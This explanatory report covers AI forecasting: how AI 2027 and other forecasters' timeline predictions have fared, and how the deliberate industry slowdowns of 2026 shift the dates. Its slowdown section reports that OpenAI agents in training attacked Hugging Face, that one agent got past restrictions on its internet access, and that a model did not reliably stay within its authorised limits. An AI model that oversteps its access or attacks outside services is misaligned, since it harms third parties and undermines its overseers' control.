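For an employer, the bigger uncertainty may be how long a capable system takes to spread. Alexander, who forecasts this separately, gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 50% chance that the gap will be less than ten years.

Adding ten years to his median of 2034 gives 2044, although adding medians is only a rough guide. His most likely scenario is faster, with capable AI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. He bases the ten-year figure partly on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to reach most jobs after it became useful for them, and on AI's faster spread so far.

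He argues that the gap could be shorter because a capable AI system could do much of the installation itself. A company adopting computers had to hire technicians and buy specialist software, whereas an AI accountant might connect itself to the ledger and train the staff to work with it. But regulation could keep AI out of some jobs for years. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% refers to a system that *could* automate white-collar work, so the accountant could keep her job for years after such a system existed.

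### Where forecasters have been wrong

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing its predictions with real measurements. An early round found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to 70–90%. The scenario predicts a cheap remote worker in July 2027, 27 months after its publication. At 70–90% of the predicted pace, that worker would arrive after 30 to 39 months, between October 2027 and mid-2028.

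The 65% average combines measures that differ widely. Second Thoughts objected that it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's contribution to research, which matters most to the scenario, was at only 17% of its predicted value, while AI companies' revenue was at 80%. A reply from the scenario's side pointed out that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November, METR's estimate put AI's contribution to research about five months ahead of *AI 2027*'s prediction.

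A measure that goes from far behind to ahead within a year is a weak basis for grading. Real acceleration may explain some of the change, but the project had relied on its own estimates of uplift, while METR had access to internal Anthropic data. The August grading also dropped some older predictions and used a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers when the scenario began. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged clearer misses too, such as the scenario's prediction that China would bring its AI projects together in mid-2026.

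Kokotajlo's record over a longer period is good. In 2021, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said in 2025 that a reader who missed the date could mistake it for a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the previous four years. That praise comes from someone who co-wrote his next scenario, but few people wrote down anything comparable before ChatGPT.

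Expert panels have tended to underestimate what AI could do on tests. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect its panel's date of 2050 to move earlier, though perhaps by less than the benchmark results imply, because the panel was forecasting professional work rather than test performance.

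Forecasts of research acceleration also look too low. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt's range overlaps the bottom of METR's range, so his forecast is probably too low but could still be right.

Greenblatt's other forecasts missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing good arguments that progress that year might be very fast, perhaps reaching an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached less than half of that. By 2026, he was underestimating AI on programming tasks that are easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that time horizons on those tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, when he had expected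 them to be about four times as long.

Predictions about agents at work have more often been too early than too late. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Near the end of the year, the best agent tested on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the projects. Programming has come closest to what he described, but mostly since late 2025.

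Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Dario Amodei has described this as a system that can work alone for days or weeks, as a smart employee would. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that the prediction was unlikely to come true. The deadline has not quite passed, but Anthropic's staff told METR this autumn that AI still helps their research mainly by assisting people.

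In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he thinks forecasters make this mistake because they rely on benchmarks. He compared OpenAI's data on real research tasks with *AI 2027* and with extrapolations of METR's trend. The length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than either had implied. Greenblatt also found that agents do worse on real tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite, but he put the gap at a factor of two or three and did not think it was growing quickly. Naam's argument is strongest as a warning against using a benchmark trend to set a date for the accountant, and weaker against METR's finding at Anthropic because he used little or no data from that company.

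Short-term accuracy hasn't shown whose timelines to trust. Epoch AI compared people's predictions about AI progress in 2025 and found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Two forecasters can expect nearly the same benchmark scores next year and still disagree by decades about when such progress will lead to automated research or a changed economy.

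Forecasters' adjustments to their models have been unreliable too. The original *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland set his median at 2030 to allow for errors in the model. In August 2026, he was glad he had, but three months later he expected a full automated researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

### What deliberate slowing does to the dates

In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, but companies sometimes did slow down in 2026. OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

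In September, after an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had announced a pause in all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most two months longer for a new flagship model.

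On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic kept training its own models and finished another unreleased one in September or October. ETV Bharat notes that METR was measuring the company's faster pace when Amodei made his appeal.

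After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to Zvi, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

How much a slowdown would delay a digital worker depends on how far the pace of progress falls and for how long. The table is for a hypothetical case in which a digital worker requires two more years of progress at the 2024–25 pace, starting in January 2027. Both the two-year figure and the dates are invented.

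| What happens | Digital worker arrives |
|---|---|
| Progress continues at twice the old pace | January 2028 |
| All progress stops for two months, then resumes at twice the old pace | March 2028 |
| The pace returns to that of 2024–25 | January 2029 |
| All progress stops for a year, then resumes at twice the old pace | January 2029 |

OpenAI's pauses were closer to the second row than the fourth, and probably milder, because staff could continue some research while training stopped. A pause at one company also has little effect on when the first digital worker arrives if a rival is only a few months behind. Returning the whole industry to its earlier pace would matter much more, but companies would have to limit their use of AI in research or slow down some other way, and each would need to trust the others to do the same.

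Forecasters treat possible government action to slow AI differently, which makes their dates harder to compare. Until August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project had not agreed whether to allow for such action, and some had assumed there would be none. Lifland and colleagues then settled on forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technology allowed. Metaculus asks when an event will actually happen, so its forecasters should include the chance of a pause. Someone who expected governments to impose a long pause could agree with Lifland about the technology and still give Metaculus a date several years later.
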